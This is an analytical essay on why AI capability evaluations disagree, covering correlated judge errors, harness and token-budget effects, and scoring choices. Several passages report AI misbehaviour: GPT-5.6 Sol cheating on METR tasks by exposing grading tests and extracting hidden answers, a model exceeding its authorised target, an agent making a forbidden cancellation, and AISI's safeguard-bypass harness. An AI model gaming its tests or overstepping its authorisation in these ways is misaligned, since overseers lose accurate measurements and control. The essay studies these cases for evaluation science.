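Pilditch and colleagues distinguish several connections between sources that can make their reports agree. Two doctors, for example, may have used the same test results, talked to each other, or had similar training. AI evaluators may likewise have analysed the same logs, compared notes before publication, or relied on the same harness or methods. These connections can produce the same pattern of agreement but expose the reports to different errors. If two evaluators analysed the same logs, a corrupted log would affect both reports. If they used separate logs and shared only their training, they would avoid that problem but could still both repeat a mistake they were taught. In the experiments that Pilditch and colleagues review, people failed to notice how redundant reports are when they rest on shared evidence, but judged the effect of a shared background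 more accurately.

The philosophers Stegenga and Menon explain that researchers ask for independence to make sure that agreement comes from the thing under study and not from a fault the methods share. They cite Ian Hacking's example of microscopes. If several kinds of microscope show the same structure, and they work by almost entirely different physical processes, the structure is unlikely to be an artefact of the equipment.

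Most pairs of tests share some parts. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticised earlier work for comparing only full independence with full dependence. In Claveau's example, two groups of physicists, OPERA and ICARUS, could each test whether neutrinos travel faster than light. They used the same neutrino beam from CERN but different detectors. A problem with the beam could have misled both groups, while a problem with one detector would have affected only the group using it.

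For language models that serve as judges, researchers have measured how far errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on a panel of nine such judges and 1,000 items. If the judges' errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on less than one item. They were all wrong on 51. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the judges fail on exactly the same items. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

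*effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)*

With k = 9, the result is 2.18. This is a useful warning, but it is an average over all the items, so it does not give the likelihood ratio of a particular verdict. All nine judges were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. If they gave identical answers on those 51, then a unanimous verdict from this panel was wrong about 15% of the time.

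A more varied panel of judges reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that shared errors remained when the model family, prompt style or random training seed was changed. Two judges that differed only in their seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Ignoring the shared errors also changed the statistical conclusions. In repeated samples from one dataset, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant result 79% of the time, while a test that counted each item once did so 52% of the time.

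However, Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that positive results from a single instrument can sometimes support a hypothesis more than positive results from several independent instruments. For example, a detector might have a 20% chance of working perfectly and otherwise give positive results at random, one time in five. Two positive results have a likelihood ratio of 7.25 if they come from the same detector, but only about 5 if they come from separate ones. A random detector rarely gives two positives in a row, so a second positive from the same detector is also evidence that it works.

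The result depends on faulty instruments giving random answers. Claveau considered instruments with a systematic bias instead, and for these the usual preference for varied evidence holds, because a biased detector repeats its mistake and a second reading from it adds no information. A missing file or a badly written scoring rule in an AI evaluation is a systematic fault, so repeating the evaluation would be a poor way to resolve the conflict between A and B. However, another article by Claveau concludes that the preference for variety is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions.

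### When extra witnesses count

Philosophers have argued about whether dependence on another source is what makes a witness worthless. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* begins with a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three equally good classmates' answers. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have the opposite one. The student should go with the majority, unless she saw Chad copy from Beth. Adam Elga accepts this, as does Thomas Kelly, who writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence," though the two disagree about how far a person should give way to others' opinions.

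Jennifer Lackey disputes the general rule about dependence. If Chad checked Beth's answer before copying it, or at least satisfied himself that she is good at logic, his agreement adds some evidence. Lackey agrees that his answer adds nothing if he copied it without thinking, but she attributes this to his irrationality. In that case he is not Beth's equal as a reasoner, so we can dismiss his answer without a rule about dependence.

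Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is equally rational. Dawn tells the sex of a chicken from the way it moves its head, while millions of other people tell it from the way it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says that a chicken is female and the millions say that it is male, an onlooker should still give each answer an even chance. The millions are completely dependent by Barnett's test, because once one of them has applied the strutting method, the others' answers can be predicted with certainty.

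Likelihood ratios give the same result and also show where Lackey's objection is right. The later users of the strutting method would give the same answer whether or not it was correct, so each of their reports has a ratio of 1. If Chad would have noticed three in ten of Beth's mistakes, and would never have rejected a correct answer, his agreement has a ratio of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. This small amount of support comes from the part of his judgement that did not depend on hers.

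When sources may not be independent, one dissenting report can strengthen the case for a claim. In *Excessive Testimony*, Dellsén imagines asking ten strangers whether protectionism would benefit the American car industry. If all ten say yes, they may belong to a society that promotes protectionism, since ten people seldom agree on such a question. This explanation is less likely if one of them says no. Dellsén argues that nine people saying yes and one saying no can therefore be a better reason to believe the claim than all ten saying yes, though unanimous agreement is still a good reason.

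The effect can be large with evaluators like A and B. Suppose there are ten of them, and a 1% chance that they share a flaw that makes all ten report the capability whether or not it exists. Unanimous positive reports would then raise the probability from 20% to only about 90%. If the capability is absent, ten positive reports are far more likely to come from the shared flaw than from ten independent errors, so even a 1% chance of the flaw leaves real doubt. With nine positive reports and one negative, the probability would be over 99.99%, because the dissent rules out the flaw. A more realistic flaw would affect most of the evaluators without determining every answer, so one dissent would be less conclusive.

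### Whether probability overlooks conflict

Someone who has read nothing about the model and someone who has read both A's and B's reports should both assign a 20% probability to the model having the capability. Schultheis argues that the two still differ in a way that matters for what each is permitted to believe.

In her example, a friend needs a kidney and three possible donors state their blood types. Adam and Arnie say they are type A, and Ollie says he is type O. Suppose half the population has each type and each donor's statement is 90% likely to be true. An infallible laboratory test shows whether two people have the same type, but not which type. The test first shows that Arnie and Ollie match, so one of them must be mistaken, and there is a 50% chance that both are type A. Nothing has yet cast doubt on Adam's statement, so it is reasonable to keep believing that he is type A.

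The test then shows that Adam matches Ollie, so all three have the same type. Anyone who still believes that Adam is type A must decide that Ollie was the one who made the mistake, and Schultheis thinks nobody is entitled to decide this. Yet the probability that Adam is type A has not changed. Before the second match, there was a 45% chance (0.9 × 0.5) that Adam and Ollie were both type A and a 5% chance (0.1 × 0.5) that both were type O. The match leaves only these two possibilities, so type A is still 90% likely.

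Schultheis compares this with a person who never heard from Arnie or Ollie and put Ollie's chance of being type A at 50% only because half the population is. When this person learns that Adam and Ollie match, she can keep her belief about Adam and conclude that Ollie is type A as well. Schultheis calls this person indifferent about Ollie, and the person with conflicting reports ambivalent. The probabilities for Adam and Ollie are the same in both cases, but only the indifferent person may keep her belief about Adam, so Schultheis concludes that rational belief is not simply a matter of high probability.

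Pollock's account directly implies her verdict. Adam's and Arnie's statements do not combine into a stronger reason, so Ollie's statement, which is as strong as either of theirs, defeats them both. Not everyone will share the intuition, though, and it weakens as the majority grows. If twenty donors had said type A and only Ollie had said type O, few people would hesitate to believe the twenty.

A defender of probability can reply that the two states of mind respond differently to further evidence, but this is true only of some evidence. Suppose one official has read nothing and another has read A's and B's reports, and a new evaluator with the same known error rates then independently reports finding the capability. Both officials go from 20% to 69%. If they learn instead that B's test environment lacked a necessary file, which makes B's result worthless, the official who has read nothing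 stays at 20%, while the one who has read both reports goes to 69%. If A's test was the worthless one, the second official drops to just under 3%. In the kidney case, learning that Ollie's statement came from somebody else's medical records would raise the ambivalent person's confidence in Adam from 90% to almost 99% and leave the indifferent person's unchanged.

A full set of probabilities can distinguish conflicting evidence from no evidence, though a single figure cannot. The full set includes how confident a person would be if she learned various further things, and these conditional probabilities differ between the two cases. Schultheis claims in her thesis that no existing theory derives the correct beliefs from probabilities, even conditional ones, though she admits she cannot prove that nobody will ever find one.

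Schultheis rejects a theory from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, on which believing something requires confidence that is high and stays high whatever the person learns that is consistent with her beliefs. Two tennis fans may both be 80% confident that Serena Williams will win, one because he has seen her beat this opponent twice and the other because he knows the results of all their matches. If Williams loses the first game, the first fan's confidence will fall further. But learning that Adam and Ollie match does not lower anyone's confidence in Adam, so on this theory people should keep their belief. Leitgeb allows the confidence required for belief to vary with the circumstances, so it could rise when the test result arrives. Schultheis replies that raising it would also eliminate unrelated beliefs held with the same confidence, such as a belief that a friend had a flu shot two years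 ago.

Another theory represents a person's opinion as a set of probabilities, like a committee whose members trust the donors to different degrees. The person may believe a claim only if every member is confident enough in it. After the second match, a member who puts Ollie's reliability at 95% and the others' at 90% would drop from 90% to 81% confidence that Adam is type A, so the person would stop believing it, as Schultheis thinks she should. Schultheis then changes the example so that Arnie's statement is known to be slightly more reliable than Ollie's. Every member now becomes more confident that Adam is type A, but Schultheis considers the belief just as unjustified as before.

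The reply about further evidence suggests a rule that people should not believe a claim if discounting one of their reports would make them more confident in it. This rule would apply to Ollie's statement. It would also forbid belief in a claim that a thousand reports support and only one opposes, so it would need some measure of how much opposition should prevent belief. The reply answers the objection that probability fails to account for conflict, but it does not show how to use probability to decide what to believe.

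An official who only has to choose between actions can use the probabilities without settling that question. She can also use them to see where an investigation would be worthwhile, since a discovery about either test could move her estimate far from 20%.

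## Results that differ because the tests were run differently

The official can start by reading how each evaluator ran its test, since results from different conditions need not conflict. She should compare the model version, test date, harness and tools, token budget, number of attempts, safeguards, scoring rule and likely size of random error. All of these can change a score, but some usually change it by a point or two and others by more than thirty.

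### Which model the evaluators tested

Two evaluators may use the same name for different systems. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed a simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts and that a newer version did better.

The differences grow over longer periods. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. A 2024 model's failure at a task and a 2026 model's success at it would conflict only if somebody had reported the failure as a fact about AI in general.

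*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the language models evaluated in academic papers with the best model publicly available at the time of each test. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Across 12,668 papers, the tested models trailed by a median of 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, only 18.4% of the full-text papers state when the tests took place, so most of these gaps depend on estimated dates. In the 746 papers that give a date and test a rated model, the median gap was 3.52 points. Both figures show a lag, but its size is uncertain.

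Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a category. Two papers might therefore disagree about whether AI can diagnose a disease simply because they tested models released two years apart. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they do not claim that newer models would have passed where older ones failed.

The same version of a model can perform differently depending on which company runs it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, sent the same questions to several open models through different hosting companies, and every model's scores varied between hosts. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and one did not receive the setting that controls how much a model reasons, so all three levels of reasoning performed alike. Epoch considers such faults the biggest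 source of evaluation errors, especially with new models.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises evaluators to catch such faults by checking whether their early results roughly match published scores and investigating large differences. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Checking against published scores is sensible debugging, but it makes the evaluator less independent. If B keeps adjusting its setup until its score matches the developer's, their agreement is weaker evidence.

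### Harness, prompt and random error

The harness can make a large difference for agents, which work through a task in many steps. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that an agent solves by changing code. Epoch reports that switching the harness changed scores on it by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. The harness also determines which tools the agent has. An agent that can search the web, for example, may find a benchmark's answers online.

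The wording of the prompt matters less on simple tests. GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions with four options each, and the popular programs for running the test each word the instructions differently. Epoch tried several prompts and several settings for the randomness of the model's output. One open model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but scores varied about as much when Epoch changed nothing.

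The standard error of a percentage shows why. If a model has a success rate of *p* on *n* questions, then:

*standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)*

A score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points (3 × √2), so chance would often produce a gap of 6 points, but gaps above 8 points would occur only about one time in twenty. An evaluator can detect smaller effects by comparing two runs question by question, because both runs then include the same easy and hard questions.

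On a test as simple as GPQA-Diamond, developers and outside evaluators usually agree. Epoch AI compared its results for eight leading models with published figures and found no significant difference for any of them. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, while Epoch measured 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Developers produced seven of the eight published figures, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch's. Their average excess was only about one point. Checking each model separately can't rule out a small general bias, but a one-point bias would rarely turn a clear failure into a success.

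### Budget, attempts and safeguards

The token limit can affect results as much as the harness. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Time horizon here means the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that one of its simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

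The token budget also affects estimates of progress. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. Two evaluators could therefore disagree about how fast models are improving just because one could afford a higher limit.

Extra tokens help more in some subjects than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that results at typical published token budgets understate performance considerably on advanced mathematics and cyber tests, but much less on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and on two software benchmarks. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by testing an exploit.

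A low limit is useful for comparing models over time. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit in one series of measurements for this reason, and acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. A model's failure in such a test doesn't show that an attacker would fail, because most attackers could afford a higher limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at around $10 and the maximum below $60.

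The running example shows how much a small budget can weaken a negative report. Suppose B's track record comes from short tasks, and B used the same budget for the disputed task. With that budget, B would find the capability in only 45% of the models that have it, and its false-positive rate would still be 10%. Its negative report would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.9, or about 0.6, instead of 1/9. Combined with A's positive report, this would put the probability of the capability at 58% rather than 20%.

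Evaluators also count attempts differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, these are 1 − (1 − *p*)^k and *p*^k. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 42% chance of three successes. The higher figure is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one to a company that wants an agent to serve its customers.

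Anthropic adds that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. B's negative result would therefore be less convincing if no model had ever completed B's tasks, because the tasks themselves might be broken.

Safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, can turn a success into a refusal. If A tested the model without its safeguards and B left them on, A measured what the underlying model can do, and B measured what an ordinary user could get from it. The same difference can distort comparisons between models. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described a test of whether a model stays within its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did. This result shows an improvement in the model itself only if Astra was also tested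 without those safeguards.

### One model, two harnesses

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. In its hard version, the agent receives a paper's code, installs the software it needs, runs the code and answers questions about the output. The team that built the benchmark also runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) at Princeton, where it tested models in a standard harness called CORE-Agent. In late 2025 the team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42%.

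Nicholas Carlini, who was not on the team, then told them that the model did far better in a harness that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, they spent three days checking his results and confirmed a score of 78%. HAL's page for the model, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, also gives a score of 33% with a general-purpose harness.

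Carlini had also found that the benchmark was marking some correct answers wrong. The people who built it had run each task three times by hand and used the results to set a range of acceptable answers. If all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, so an answer that differed by a rounding error failed. Other tasks had unclear instructions, and the automatic grader rejected reasonable interpretations of them. These faults were harder to notice when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to reveal them.

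The team read Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks and accepted all of them. It removed another task because the dataset the paper used was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%. The benchmark's page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists 77.78% for the run and 95.5% after manual validation, and the authors declared the benchmark solved.

The new harness therefore added 36 points and the corrections another 17. The page gives a corrected score for this run only, so the 95% is not comparable with other models' scores, some of which might also rise if someone checked their failures by hand.

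Before the corrections, the effect of the harness varied widely among Anthropic's models:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 beats the newer Opus 4.5 by nine points in the CORE-Agent harness but loses by 36 in Claude Code. Running two models in the same harness therefore does not establish which is better, and no fixed correction can convert a score from one harness into a score from the other. The authors are unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones.

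The original 42% was an accurate score for the model in CORE-Agent under the original grading. Carlini's result undercut the inference that Opus 4.5 could reproduce only about two-fifths of the papers. It also led the authors to doubt that one harness could serve all models, and they began considering harnesses suited to particular models. They did not treat the solved benchmark as proof that agents can reproduce research in general, since they had selected papers whose code ran in under 45 minutes and had asked about only some of each paper's results.

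The team could settle this conflict in days because it could run Carlini's harness and read the model's answers. With only two published percentages, it would have had to guess why they differed.

### Successes that break the rules

The disputed answers in CORE-Bench were correct, so it was fairly easy to decide how to score them. It is harder to score a success that a model achieved by cheating. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. By this definition, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In its intermediate submissions for one task, Sol hid code that would reveal the tests used to grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected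 answer.

METR estimated Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate in three ways. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's standard practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

Each of these treatments affects the result. A model that cheats might have been able to finish the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success may credit the model with an ability it lacks. Leaving it out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a model this capable.

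METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. The highest was at least 23 times the lowest and far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you're barefoot and over 3,000 when you're wearing boots. The same kind of scoring decision only doubled the estimate for GPT-5.4. The choice of tasks can also change these estimates, though much less. When METR updated its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

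METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is reasonable, but it is less independent than METR's own measurement would have been. METR accepts no payment for such work, but OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

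### Which harness suits which claim

Whether A and B should have used the same harness depends on what they were trying to show. In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI separates claims about a model's strongest performance, claims about how models compare, and claims about safeguards.

OpenAI recommends measuring a model's strongest performance with the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important information from earlier in a long run.

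To compare models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use one harness for all the models or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as an example. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January, it announced the change and retested models under the new conditions.

Evaluators should test safeguards with the strongest attack a realistic opponent could make on a stated budget. When AISI found its general method of bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards, it built a harness that kept the attack in place throughout a conversation and applied it to each malicious query. Another tester who tried only simple prompts might have found that the safeguards worked. Both results would be correct for the attacks tried, but a company could use only AISI's to judge whether it was safe from experts.

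Organizations other than OpenAI also make this distinction. Epoch recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and leading commercial products to find the limits of what models can do. The International Network says scoring should always be comparable, but the conditions under which a model produces its answers may vary with the purpose of the test.

An evaluator who adapts a harness to a model risks adapting it to the test questions. The International Network therefore tells evaluators to adjust the harness on one set of questions and report results from another. If A had refined its harness on the tasks it reported, its success would be weaker evidence that the model could break into networks it had not seen.

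### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the benchmark, uses a deliberately simple standard harness so that models from different companies face the same conditions.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised this harness after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

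When OpenAI released Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves reasoning and uses compaction. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, so on these games the choice of harness mattered more than the reasoning setting.

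Both scores are correct. The standard harness shows how models compare when each has to decide for itself which notes to keep. The richer harness shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with rival models' scores would be unfair for the same reason, since their scores can also depend on the harness. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's test but cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia.

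OpenAI has an interest in which harness people use. It recommends that anyone comparing models rely on tests that retain reasoning and use compaction, as its own products do. It also asks evaluators testing capabilities to run its models at least once in Codex, its coding tool. These choices can raise scores on public benchmarks, which attract customers. In a test for dangerous capabilities, they may instead reveal a reason to restrict the model, so the advice can work against OpenAI's commercial interest.

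This interest does not cast doubt on the 99.9%, because ARC Prize ran the test itself. It matters more when OpenAI suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. The CORE-Bench results show that some models can gain much more than others from a particular harness, and a company can train its models to work well with its own harness. Running every model in Codex could therefore favour OpenAI's models, even though the conditions would be identical.

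## Results that differ because different things were measured

Two evaluators can give the same model the same harness and budget and still disagree because they measure different things. Suppose evaluator A counts every break-in as a success, while evaluator B counts only those that the target company's security team fails to notice. If the model always gets in but is always noticed, A will report a success rate of 100% and B will report 0%, however many times they repeat their tests. Both results are correct, and an official who knows how each evaluator counts successes can use both. Officials often don't know this, because evaluators publish scores without explaining what a higher score means.

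### What a score assumes about ability

Evaluators can measure different things even when they mark the same answers. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every score depends on a theory of what it means to be capable, and that evaluators rarely state theirs. Most benchmarks report the share of questions a model answers correctly. This follows classical test theory, which assumes that:

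*observed score = true score + random error*

Item response theory, which many school tests use, treats ability as a hidden quantity and lets questions differ. In its simplest form:

*chance of a correct answer = σ(aθ − b)*

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of answering a question of difficulty 1 correctly and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3. Two models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly get the same score under classical test theory, but their ability estimates under item response theory may differ, depending on which questions each got wrong.

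Jo and Wilson applied both theories to seven small open models. One model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but its estimated ability under item response theory was lower on sarcasm because those questions were easier. The two theories generally ranked the models in the same order, so the choice of theory mattered less for comparing models.

Evaluators can disagree about what is wrong with a model because they divide ability into different skills. Using one list of skills, Jo and Wilson attributed poor answers about movie recommendations entirely to weak social reasoning. Using another that also included world knowledge, they attributed many of the same mistakes to a lack of knowledge, so the models' social reasoning scores were much higher. Two evaluators could therefore read identical answers and recommend different improvements. Rerunning the same questions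 would not resolve their disagreement; they would need questions that require social reasoning but little world knowledge. Jo and Wilson chose both lists as demonstrations, so their results don't establish which diagnosis is right.

Classical test theory also assumes that errors average out to zero. Jo and Wilson think this assumption often fails for AI models, because the wording of a question can shift their scores systematically. A benchmark usually has one wording for each question, and the same few people write all the questions. If their style suits a model, its score will be too high, and adding more questions in that style will narrow the margin of error without correcting the score. Two benchmarks written in different styles could therefore both be very repeatable and keep disagreeing.

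Jo and Wilson want evaluators to publish a card that explains what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which conditions they held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under other plausible theories. One objection is that a benchmark only has to predict how a model will do in real use, whatever it measures. Jo and Wilson agree that real use is the final test, but reply that unclear scores can hide the ways a model fails and make people overconfident.

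### A consistent judge that missed forbidden actions

The language-model judge from the first section repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. The benchmark, tau2-bench, has an AI agent serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The agent must follow a written policy and can change a database of orders and reservations. An episode is one customer's conversation from start to finish. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, two OpenAI models worked through 90 tasks repeatedly, which produced 2,160 episodes. Four methods then scored each one:

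- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key.
- The judge reads the conversation and the agent's actions, without the answer key or the policy.
- A second version of the judge also reads the policy.
- A rule-based check compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

In one episode, the agent cancels a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy forbids it, and the conversation ends politely. The judge passes the episode, but the benchmark's scoring fails it because the database is wrong. The rule-based check identifies the error as a forbidden change.

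In most of the disagreements, the judge passed an episode that the benchmark's scoring failed. The benchmark's scoring failed 1,007 episodes, and the judge passed 929 of them (92.3%). The judge also passed 98.5% of the 1,153 episodes that the benchmark's scoring passed, failing only 17. A pass from the judge therefore had a likelihood ratio of only 1.07 in favour of success. A fail had a ratio of about 5 in favour of failure, but the judge rarely gave one. The judge's consistency is also less impressive than it sounds, because it passed about 96% of all episodes, and two unrelated verdicts with that pass rate would match about 92% of the time.

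These figures depend on the answer key being correct. To provide an independent standard, two annotators labelled 120 episodes without seeing the automatic scores. For each episode, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They settled disagreements in a meeting. The table shows how often each method agreed with the final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes. The last column covers the 11 episodes in the sample where the annotators confirmed a forbidden change.

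| Method | Request handled | Policy followed | Right decision on database | Forbidden changes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scoring | 82% | 65% | 76% | 0 of 11 |
| Judge | 58% | 67% | 58% | 11 of 11 |
| Judge with policy | 62% | 67% | 60% | 11 of 11 |
| Rule-based check | 77% | 60% | 71% | 0 of 11 |
| Passing everything | 57% | 69% | 56% | 11 of 11 |

The annotators found 53 episodes in which the agent made the wrong decision about the database. The benchmark's scoring caught 40 of them, the rule-based check 24 and the judge 8. The rule-based check found all the forbidden changes and 13 cases where the agent failed to make a necessary change. However, it tests only whether a change happened, so it missed 25 episodes in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The benchmark's scoring was the most accurate overall, but it failed 9 of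 the 55 episodes that the annotators considered correct in every respect. None of the methods judged policy compliance better than a rule that passes everything.

The paper concludes that the methods measure different properties. The judge's results don't support this conclusion, because its agreement with the annotators was within two points of the pass-everything rule's on all three questions. The judge may have been responding to how smoothly the conversation went, but the annotators did not label smoothness, so there is no evidence that it measured even that well. We need some reason to think that each test measures something before we explain a disagreement by saying that they measure different things.

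A lack of information does not explain the judge's errors either. When it received the full conversation instead of a shortened one, it still passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed 6 of them when it judged without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes, up from 11 without it. Adding the policy therefore made the same judge far harsher and less accurate overall.

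The study included only 11 forbidden changes, the cases that matter most. Its two annotators were its sole author and a colleague. The rule-based check also had an advantage over the judge because it used the answer key to determine whether each task called for a change. To use such a check, a company would first have to record whether each type of request calls for a change. But even consistent passes from the judge should not reassure a company that cares about unauthorised changes to its database.

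### Disagreement about the standard

The human annotators also found policy compliance hard to judge. At first they agreed on only 65% of episodes, though they had read the same policy. They then met and decided that an agent complied if it corrected its mistake before the conversation ended, which the policy had left open. When they relabelled the episodes separately, they agreed on 74%.

Longer documents leave more such questions open. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three models to judge whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole document, the user's request and the response. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant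 or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini.

The judges' overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42. This statistic shows how far a group of judges agrees beyond what chance would produce:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On average, the three judges flagged 40% of the responses. Two judges who each flagged 40% at random would both flag a response 16% of the time and both pass it 36% of the time, so they would agree 52% of the time. The actual pairs of judges agreed 67.5%, 72.4% and 76.8% of the time, or 72% on average. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.42, which researchers usually call moderate.

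Differences in general strictness explain only part of this. Claude's flag rate was 12.6 percentage points higher than o3's, which means the two had to disagree on at least 12.6% of the responses. They disagreed on 32.5%, so each must have flagged many responses that the other passed.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied a detailed list of other topics. o3 graded the response as compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude graded it as factually inaccurate because it omitted two well-established theories. Both agreed on what the response contained, so further testing of the model could not have resolved the disagreement. In another case, the model gave an educational example of how a bank might assess loans. o3 faulted the response for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice,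 while Claude found no violation.

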